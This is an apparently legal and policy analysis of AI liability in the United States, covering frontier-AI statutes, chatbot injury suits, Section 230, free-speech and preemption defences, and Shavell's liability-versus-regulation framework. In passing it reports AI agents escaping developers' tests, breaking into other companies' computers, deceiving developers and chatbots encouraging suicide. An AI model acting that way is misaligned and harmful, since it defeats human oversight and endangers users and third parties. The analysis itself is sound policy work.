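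| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Never | Developers and users of "high-risk" AI | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Attorney general |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Developers and users of software that influences decisions on jobs, housing, credit and similar matters | Document the software, notify consumers and offer human review | Attorney general |

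The main law on catastrophes is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

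A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its tests for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its protections against model theft. The law does not prescribe particular tests or a level of safety, so a developer that promises more tests than its competitors must run more. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies" commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the loss of stronger safety and liability provisions to technology industry lobbying.

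Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and they are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties, and far less for the largest. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer must report a loss of control within 15 days, but only if it caused death or bodily injury. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer would probably not have to report it, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law would not apply at all to a chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide.

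The version of New York's RAISE Act the legislature passed in 2025 was tougher than the amended law. It banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that it allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 largely follow California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

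According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final act lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services write rules for frontier AI developers. That power, which California's law largely lacks, makes the office the closest thing in the United States to a regulator of advanced AI. *Loper Bright* does not bind New York's courts, and even under its reasoning an express power to write rules would carry considerable weight.

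Illinois went further on outside checks by requiring yearly audits. Latham & Watkins (2026) calls this requirement a first, with no equivalent in the California or New York laws on advanced models. California responded in September with two laws about auditors. One sets criteria for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a public registry of auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The registry does not have to open until 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a software trade group opposed both laws because national and international standards are still developing. The objection is reasonable, since an audit can't be much better than the standard the auditor applies.

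### Colorado's vanished duty of care

Colorado came closest to a general duty of care for AI, with a 2024 act that never took effect. The act required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess the systems' effects every year. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. By the end of that month, a judge had temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the act, PPC Land (2026) reports. The legislature repealed it in May.

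The replacement drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Developers must instead give their customers documents on a system's intended uses and known limitations. A person denied a job or a loan partly because of the system can ask for a human to reconsider. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix the problem first.

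Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says that xAI's case could delay even these duties, and PPC Land reports that the April order also covers any law amending the original act. So far, litigation in Colorado has removed a safety duty rather than created one.

### The bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act is the federal bill that would change the chatbot cases most directly. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, so judges would no longer have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Injured people could sue developers in federal court for defective design, missing warnings and similar faults. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and neither chamber appears to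 have voted on it.

In autumn 2026 the focus shifted to AI agents. Senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, to give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). This would fill a gap in product liability law, which generally covers injuries and property damage but not purely financial losses, the kind a company usually suffers when an agent breaks into its systems. Negligence law often has the same limit. The proposal is still far from becoming law.

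Several advocates want Congress to impose a duty of care for children's safety. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cites an October 2026 test by Common Sense Media, which found that a version of ChatGPT for teenagers did not reliably direct users in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group argues that mandatory risk assessments would probably have revealed the problem before release. That is plausible, but OpenAI presumably tested the product already, so the value of mandatory assessments would depend largely on who judged the results.

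Florida's attorney general is asking for new legislation while his lawsuit against OpenAI is pending. He wants companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes to face heavy fines, pay victims and accept outside monitors (Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). His proposal suggests he considers existing law insufficient, which OpenAI's lawyers may point out.

### How a statute can help someone sue

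The most direct way is to create a right to sue. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can seek a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). The minimum matters most when individual harms are small. If an operator left out a required reminder for 50,000 minors and a court counted one violation for each, the minimum would be $50 million. Each plaintiff would still have to show an injury, and a missing reminder may not have caused one.

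Adam's Law also lets a child or parent sue (GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026)). The laws on advanced models give private parties much less scope to sue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits. California's SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek penalties but does not expressly bar private suits.

A statute can also support a claim of negligence per se, which some of the families have already made. California law presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

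SB 243 fits these conditions much better than the criminal statutes that some of the families' lawyers have cited so far. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), it requires operators to have protocols to detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The Raines cannot use it because Adam died before it took effect. The family of Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026, might be able to, but they would have to show that ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot and that the law protects a user in Lebanon.

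Companies would like compliance with a statute to protect them from lawsuits. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, because a statute may set only a minimum. Legislators can change this. Colorado's 2024 act directed courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it met the act's requirements, and an early version of California's auditing bill would have given certified developers a defence in injury suits. Neither StateScoop nor Xinhua mentions such a defence in the law that Newsom signed. California has otherwise kept regulation and lawsuits separate. SB 53 preserves every right and remedy under existing law, and SB 243 takes the same approach.

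These defences strongly affect whether legislatures or courts set the rules. If passing an audit blocked a lawsuit, whoever writes the audit standard would decide how careful a developer has to be, and juries would have little influence. Without such a defence, a company that passes every audit can still lose at trial.

Mandatory disclosure helps plaintiffs too. A jury that doesn't know what careful developers do could compare a company's published framework with those of its competitors. A company that has written about a danger in its framework will also struggle to call it unforeseeable. SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risks from public records requests, but that exemption covers requests to the state and does not obviously stop a judge from ordering a developer to hand over its own copies.

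SB 53 also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks. If one of them shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Such a suit would be about employment, but it could bring internal safety disputes into open court.

### Who could enforce the White House Accord

In December the administration added deadlines to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are supposed to choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check.

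No agency can fine companies simply for missing these deadlines, because no statute requires companies to meet them. An injured person would also struggle to sue for breach, because a political commitment to the government is not normally a contract for the benefit of the public. Enforcement would have to come through laws on other subjects.

California's SB 53 offers the firmest route to making voluntary standards binding. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices. If a company wrote the January standards into its framework, California's attorney general could seek penalties for ignoring them, making a voluntary federal commitment binding under state law. The company could avoid this by describing the standards in general terms without promising to meet them.

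Consumer protection law is the other main way to enforce voluntary commitments. Suppose a developer announces that outside experts test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, then skips the tests to release a model ahead of a competitor. The FTC could call that deceptive, as it has with other false claims about AI, but it might struggle to show that the promise mattered to customers, few of whom read technical commitments.

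The same announcement could also violate SB 53, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The law does not require proof that any consumer relied on the statements, so it is a better tool than Section 5 for promises about rare disasters, although its maximum penalty is low.

The choice of enforcer matters because the President now controls the FTC. An administration that presents the accord as a success has little reason to accuse its signatories of deception. State attorneys general don't answer to the President, and eight of them already cite OpenAI's broken pledges in their October suits. A New York law that took effect in February 2026 also lets the state's attorney general pursue unfair and abusive practices, not just deceptive ones (New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026)).

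Mandatory frameworks make it harder for developers to avoid such claims by promising less, because they have to publish something, but each developer still decides how much to commit to.

### When subscribers sue over safety

Litigation can also discourage safety measures. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

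The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to delay better products restrict what customers can buy, much as they would by agreeing to cut output. Winning plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, but it is hard to prove that an agreement existed. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must include facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. Several executives can publicly favour a slowdown without having agreed to one. The Constitution also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would limit competition.

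If the companies did agree to slow down, a safety justification might not protect them under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. A court could treat a joint pause in AI training the same way. Sharing information about incidents or test methods carries much less antitrust risk because it does not limit what any company sells.

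The suit may therefore fail and still make company lawyers more cautious about what executives discuss with competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

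Congress could require every developer to delay a dangerous model until it passed a test, and the developers would then be obeying the law rather than making an agreement that might violate antitrust law. Neither lawsuits nor voluntary commitments can do this. The White House's involvement in the accord does not provide the same protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval by officials does not make an agreement between competitors legal. The accord's current terms carry little antitrust risk, since hiring an auditor restricts nobody's output, but a future version that limited training would carry much more.

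### The European contrast

The European Union has a regulator with powers that American agencies lack. Its 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect those models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A developer with revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

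The Commission is about to test these powers on the same incidents that the FTC is investigating and that Iowa has sued over. Reuters reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers the tests from which the companies' agents escaped, which could give the companies a defence, so a court is still needed to interpret the law even with a written statute and a dedicated regulator.

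However, a separate European directive on product liability settles a question still open in San Francisco by treating software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

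## Defences and federal preemption that could stop the lawsuits

Under Europe's new directive, injured people do not have to argue that software is a product. An American family could win that argument and still lose, because federal law may block a claim that state law allows. Companies have three main federal defences, and the U.S. Supreme Court has the final say on each. Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields online services from liability for content that other people supply. The First Amendment protects speech. Preemption can defeat a state-law claim that conflicts with a federal statute.

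### Section 230 and the author of a chatbot's words

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The protection does not cover information that the service is "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing.

Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a typical use of the Section 230 defence. A federal judge in California dismissed a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while it carried fraudulent crypto apps. Section 230 barred the claims because other companies had made the apps, though the plaintiffs may amend their claims. The suit concerned Google's own advertising, so states that accuse OpenAI of false claims about safety could face the same defence.

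A chatbot company could argue that its model only rearranges other people's information, because it learned from text that millions of people wrote and answers prompts that users write. Appeals courts have protected search engines that display excerpts from websites, and an AI summary of a web page looks similar. Character.AI had a stronger version of this argument than most companies, since its users wrote the descriptions of many of its characters.

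Unlike a search excerpt, a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager usually has no outside author. In a 2008 case against the website Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit held that a service loses Section 230 protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A developer trains the model that generates every word of the reply, so it is hard to see how the developer could avoid being at least partly responsible. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a 2023 hearing, when he said that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking and choosing other people's content. Social media companies are in a stronger position. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn a young woman's victory, arguing that other people's content, not the platforms, had addicted her.

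No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a company against an injured person's claim over its chatbot's own words. Character Technologies did not rely on the defence when it tried to have *Garcia* dismissed, which suggests that its lawyers doubted it. In the closest ruling, from August 2025, a federal judge held that Section 230 overrode a California law requiring large platforms to remove deceptive AI-made election videos. But those platforms were only hosting videos that users had posted, so the ruling would not help a company whose own model made the video.

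The defence also became less useful in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 social media addiction suits proceed without deciding whether Section 230 covers them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The court held that the statute is a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit, so a company that loses an early motion generally must wait until the end of the case to appeal. Masnick and Beadon (*section 230*, a collection of blog posts) object that the statute's main value was to end bad cases before they became expensive. They are right that weak suits will now cost more to defend. Chatbot companies in western federal courts may have to hand over internal documents, and perhaps face a jury, before a higher court considers the defence.

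### Chatbot output as speech

The First Amendment restricts only the government, but it also applies to lawsuits between private parties because a court uses government power when it awards damages under state law, as the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A chatbot company can therefore argue that a jury would punish it for speech.

Two Supreme Court decisions support the argument that the First Amendment protects AI output. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that games are speech even though the player takes part in the story, and that California had not proved that violent games harm children. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority reasoned that a social media company expresses itself when it chooses which posts to display. A developer arguably makes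 similar choices when it trains a model to prefer some answers over others. Users also have a right to receive information, and that right doesn't obviously depend on whether a human wrote the information.

The opinions in *Moody* give plaintiffs a good reply to a First Amendment defence. The majority did not decide whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to what users do online, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI system. Plaintiffs can point out that a developer doesn't choose, or even see, the sentence its model sends to a particular child.

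Judge Conway shared these doubts in *Garcia*, the main ruling so far on this defence in a chatbot injury case. She let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech. The company compared its characters to those in games and films, but she found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were, but she also did not hold that chatbot output lacks protection. The case settled before she could return to the question.

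Other judges may well be less doubtful that chatbot output is speech. People use chatbots to read, write and argue, and if none of the output counted as speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. Even if the output is speech, a family can still win, provided its lawsuit is about something other than what the chatbot said.

### When a design rule regulates speech

Courts apply strict scrutiny, a test that laws rarely survive, to rules that target the content of speech. They are more lenient with rules that apply regardless of content, as a limit on session length would. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court used a more lenient test to uphold a Texas law that makes pornography sites check their visitors' ages. That ruling should help plaintiffs who say a chatbot needed an age check.

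A claim that ChatGPT flattered a suicidal user is much harder to describe without referring to what the chatbot said, because the jury has to read the words to decide whether they were dangerous. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit against the publisher of a mushroom guide by two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. ChatGPT resembles the guide when it discusses philosophy, but its advice on a dose of medicine is closer to the chart.

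Speech that helps cause a death can lose First Amendment protection, although courts disagree about when. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager told her boyfriend by phone to get back into a truck filling with carbon monoxide. In a 2014 case about a man who urged strangers online to kill themselves, Minnesota's highest court held that a state can punish people for assisting a suicide but not merely for encouraging or advising one. Both were criminal cases, but if civil courts followed Minnesota, a family could sue much more easily over instructions for a method than over sympathetic agreement that life is not worth living.

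OpenAI has also raised a free speech defence in the Florida State University case. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow of one of the victims replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company. Her best precedent is probably *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI will not concede that.

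The rulings in other AI cases are mixed. In May 2025 a Georgia judge threw out a radio host's defamation suit over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. He lost partly because he could not show that OpenAI was at fault, as the First Amendment requires in such cases. The federal judge who rejected California's law on removing election deepfakes also struck down a companion law on free speech grounds. But a district court refused xAI's request to block a California law that requires companies to disclose what data they train their models on. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that xAI has appealed.

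### Why lawsuits often survive preemption

Federal law displaces state law in three ways. In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it overrides. In field preemption, the federal government regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. In conflict preemption, state law gives way when obeying both laws is impossible or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. All three require a federal law, and Congress has passed no general law on AI.

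Lawsuits often survive even where federal control is strong. Only the federal government regulates nuclear safety, yet in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this did not bar a $10 million punitive damages award to the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium. Congress had assumed that injured people could still sue under state law, and the Court was reluctant to leave them without a remedy. A damages award also controls a company less directly than a regulation does, because the company can pay it and carry on as before.

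The wording of a federal statute can also let a lawsuit proceed. The federal boat safety law overrides any state "law or regulation" that differs from federal standards. In 2002 the Supreme Court unanimously read those words as covering rules that states enact but not injury suits, so a man could sue the maker of an engine whose unguarded propeller killed his wife.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), by contrast, federal law barred states from imposing different "requirements" on medical devices, and the Court held that these include the duties that juries enforce. A patient injured by a catheter that the FDA had approved after a detailed review therefore could not sue over its design. If Congress required AI models to be licensed before release and barred states from imposing different "requirements" on them, it could end many of the chatbot suits.

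### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to identify the most burdensome ones. He also told the FTC and the FCC to look for ways federal law might displace state AI laws, and asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress to preempt those laws, except the ones on child safety.

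The order itself displaced no state laws, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains. They stay in force until a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) made the same point the day after the signing, criticising headlines that said Trump had blocked the states from passing AI laws. The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. A President can order his officials to sue a state, but he cannot make law for the states unless Congress has given him that power.

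An agency's regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency the authority to do so, but a policy statement cannot, because it is not legally binding. The FTC's proposed policy statement on steering chatbots therefore would not override Colorado's law or any other state law, even in final form. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), which is unrelated to the chatbot case, the Supreme Court also said that state law is not overridden merely because it may upset federal enforcement priorities.

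According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the order can stop a state law only after the Commerce Department identifies the law and refers it to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a judge grants an injunction. The law firm expects this to be slow. The Attorney General created the task force on January 9, 2026, in the Justice Department memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which criticised the "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

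### The Justice Department in court

The Justice Department does not appear to have filed its own lawsuit against a state AI law, but it has supported xAI in two such lawsuits. In April 2026 it joined xAI's case against Colorado, the department's first intervention in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Justice Department's main argument against Colorado's AI law was that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, not that federal law preempted it. The department objected that the law required companies to prevent their products from unintentionally disadvantaging people of a particular race or sex, but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes these as two separate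 complaints, that the law compelled discrimination and that it also permitted it.

A judge paused enforcement and Colorado's legislature then repealed the law, so no court appears to have ruled on whether the department was right. The repealed law was still at the centre of the FTC's July proposal, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). If the department had won on equal protection, the ruling would have threatened other states' laws on algorithmic discrimination, but not a negligence suit over a teenager's death.

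In August the department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualised images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A federal judge refused to block the ban, though the challenge can continue. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favoured the state.

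Trump's order also suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The argument is even weaker against negligence law, which applies to every kind of business.

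### What an agency's view on preemption is worth

Chevron deference never covered an agency's bare conclusion that federal law overrides state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient who lost her arm after a drug injection sued the manufacturer, which argued that the FDA's approval of the drug's label barred her suit. The FDA had recently declared that its approval preempted such claims, but the Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight because the agency had reversed its earlier position without asking for public comment. The Court said it would give an agency's explanation of how state law affects a federal program only Skidmore weight, which depends on how persuasive the explanation is.

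*Loper Bright* affects preemption because preemption often depends on what a federal statute means, and judges now decide that for themselves, as they did when the CFTC claimed authority over sports betting. If the FCC issued an AI disclosure standard and declared that the standard overrode state laws, the agency would first have to persuade a court that its statutes, which mainly concern telephones, broadcasting and cable, let it regulate AI developers at all.

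An agency can still influence a case by explaining the purpose of its rules, which can help an injured person. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a family sued over a death in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. The carmaker said federal rules had deliberately let it choose which type of belt to install. The government told the Supreme Court that regulators had not meant to protect that choice, and the suit went ahead.

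### The bills in Congress

Congress could override state AI laws, but it has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The Institute for Law & AI says the moratorium would have replaced all state laws aimed specifically at AI with "essentially nothing". Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were seeking support for similar language that November.

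Later proposals would pair preemption with federal safety duties. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would displace some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's duties would include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LawAI opposed the draft as written but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

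Obernolte's next bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dates from July and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas concerning catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models as targets. The preemption clause has no expiry date. State attorneys general could instead enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

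The families' suits would survive. The bill preserves state laws that protect minors from AI, as well as generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, such as negligence and product liability. Its preemption clause does cover any state "requirement", the word that defeated the catheter claim, but the exception for general laws should protect an ordinary injury suit. Iowa's claim about testing autonomous agents is more vulnerable to preemption. If a judge there ordered OpenAI to hire outside auditors, the company could argue that the order imposed a new obligation in an area the bill closes to the states. The bill would also give licensed auditors immunity over catastrophes linked to models they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone.

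The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, another draft, would also preserve generally applicable law and common law, according to the National Law Review. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on the most advanced developers, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Its effect is harder to judge because nobody had published the text as of mid-September. If the final version made the federal duty of care exclusive, it could remove many claims that the House bill would preserve.

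Congress could block these lawsuits with very few words. Under federal car safety law, meeting a safety standard "does not exempt" a manufacturer from common-law liability. An amendment that Representative Brian Mast offered to the House Transportation Committee (2026) in May would change this to "exempts" for claims that a car should have exceeded the standard. A similar sentence in an AI law would protect a developer that had run every required test from liability for not running a better one.

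Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard without ending the differences among state laws. Trump can veto a bill that he thinks preempts too little state law, and Democrats have little reason to pass one that takes away injured families' claims.

### The defence with the widest reach

As the law stands, the First Amendment could block the most lawsuits. It could defeat the families' claims, some of the states' claims and parts of the state chatbot laws in both state and federal courts, and Congress could not reverse the result by statute. False advertising claims would mostly survive because the First Amendment does not protect false commercial speech. Claims about agents that break into computers would also mostly survive because the harm comes from what the software does rather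 than from speech.

The Florida State University case may produce the next ruling, but the judge could dismiss it for lack of a duty to warn, without ruling on the free speech defence. The San Francisco proceeding would be a better test of that defence, because Judge Schulman will probably have to decide whether the families are suing over ChatGPT's design or over its words. If he decided they are suing over its words and the First Appellate District agreed, most of the 33 suits would probably fail, and so would similar claims elsewhere in California.

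## Whether lawsuits can prevent harm that has not yet happened

If Judge Schulman lets the San Francisco cases go to trial, the juries will hear about people who have already died or fallen ill. A lawsuit protects future users only indirectly, by making developers expect to pay for harm, which gives them a reason to avoid it. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when that works, comparing the threat of lawsuits with rules that a company must follow before anyone is hurt.

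### Shavell's comparison

Shavell compared liability with regulation on four points. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company knows more than a regulator about the risk and the cost of reducing it. It works badly when the company could not pay for the harm, or when the victims are unlikely to sue. Liability also costs less to administer, because a regulator has to inspect every company, while courts are needed only after an injury.

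He thought that knowledge and administrative cost usually favour liability, while the risk that companies cannot pay damages or will not be sued favours regulation. There are exceptions. For example, a regulator may know more than the companies when understanding a risk takes research that no single company would fund.

The balance is quite different for different AI harms:

| | A companion chatbot harms a teenager | An advanced model helps someone start an epidemic |
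|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer, which holds the conversations and test results | The developer knows the model, but governments know more about biological weapons |
| Could the developer pay? | A large one could, a start-up perhaps not | No |
| Would it face a suit? | Often, if the family finds the conversations | Only if someone traced the attack to the model |
| Which system costs less to run? | Probably liability, because there are many apps to inspect | Probably regulation, because there are few developers to inspect |

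A developer's ability to pay damages affects how much reason it has to prevent an accident. Suppose a developer can spend $6 million on safeguards that cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The safeguards reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $2 million, a saving of $8 million, which is more than they cost. A developer that would have to pay the full $1 billion therefore has good reason to buy them.

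A developer with only $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, however bad the accident. Spending $6 million on safeguards would cut its expected liability from $0.5 million to $0.1 million, a saving of only $0.4 million, so it skips the safeguards. The developer would need $750 million in assets for the safeguards to pay for themselves.

A rich developer may skip the safeguards too if it expects to avoid liability in some cases. If victims of such an accident would win only half the time, the safeguards save the developer $4 million, which is again less than they cost. The savings cover the cost only if the victims' chance of winning is at least 75 percent.

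These figures assume that the developer pays whether or not it was careless. Under negligence law, a developer that bought the safeguards would usually owe nothing, so the small company would save $0.5 million instead of $0.4 million, which hardly changes its decision. Companies also care about their reputations, and their staff may care about the victims, but neither motive depends on the law.

A regulator could order both companies to buy the safeguards, but it might order the wrong ones. If the safeguards actually cut the chance of an accident only to 0.6 percent, they would cost $6 million and reduce expected harm by $4 million, and the developer's engineers might know this when the regulator did not. Shavell concluded that a society should generally use both regulation and liability. American law already does so for cars, since a driver who kept to the speed limit can still be liable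 for driving carelessly.

### Character.AI runs out of money

Character.AI is a real defendant that may be unable to pay. It settled with several families in January 2026, and the court filings on the settlement contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). In October the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while a court supervises its debts and the sale of its assets. It reported assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million each, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). Little of what Google paid for its licence in 2024 can have stayed in the company.

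Character.AI's chief executive blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* says the company attributed its failure to high development costs. Both explanations could be true, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that lawsuits alone can close down a chatbot company.

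A buyer of a whole company normally takes on its debts and lawsuits. In bankruptcy, a company can sell assets free and clear of claims against them, and its creditors must seek payment from the proceeds instead (Morgan Lewis, *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, 2026). *Wired* reported that Disney had asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could get its safety technology and other intellectual property without the legal problems, according to *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026). The terms of Disney's bid fit that report. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property and, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), said it would hire most of the workforce.

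Disney did not run the app, and the families may be better off with a share of $20 million than with a company nobody would buy. Still, the licence and the staff can move elsewhere while a company with little left remains responsible for past injuries.

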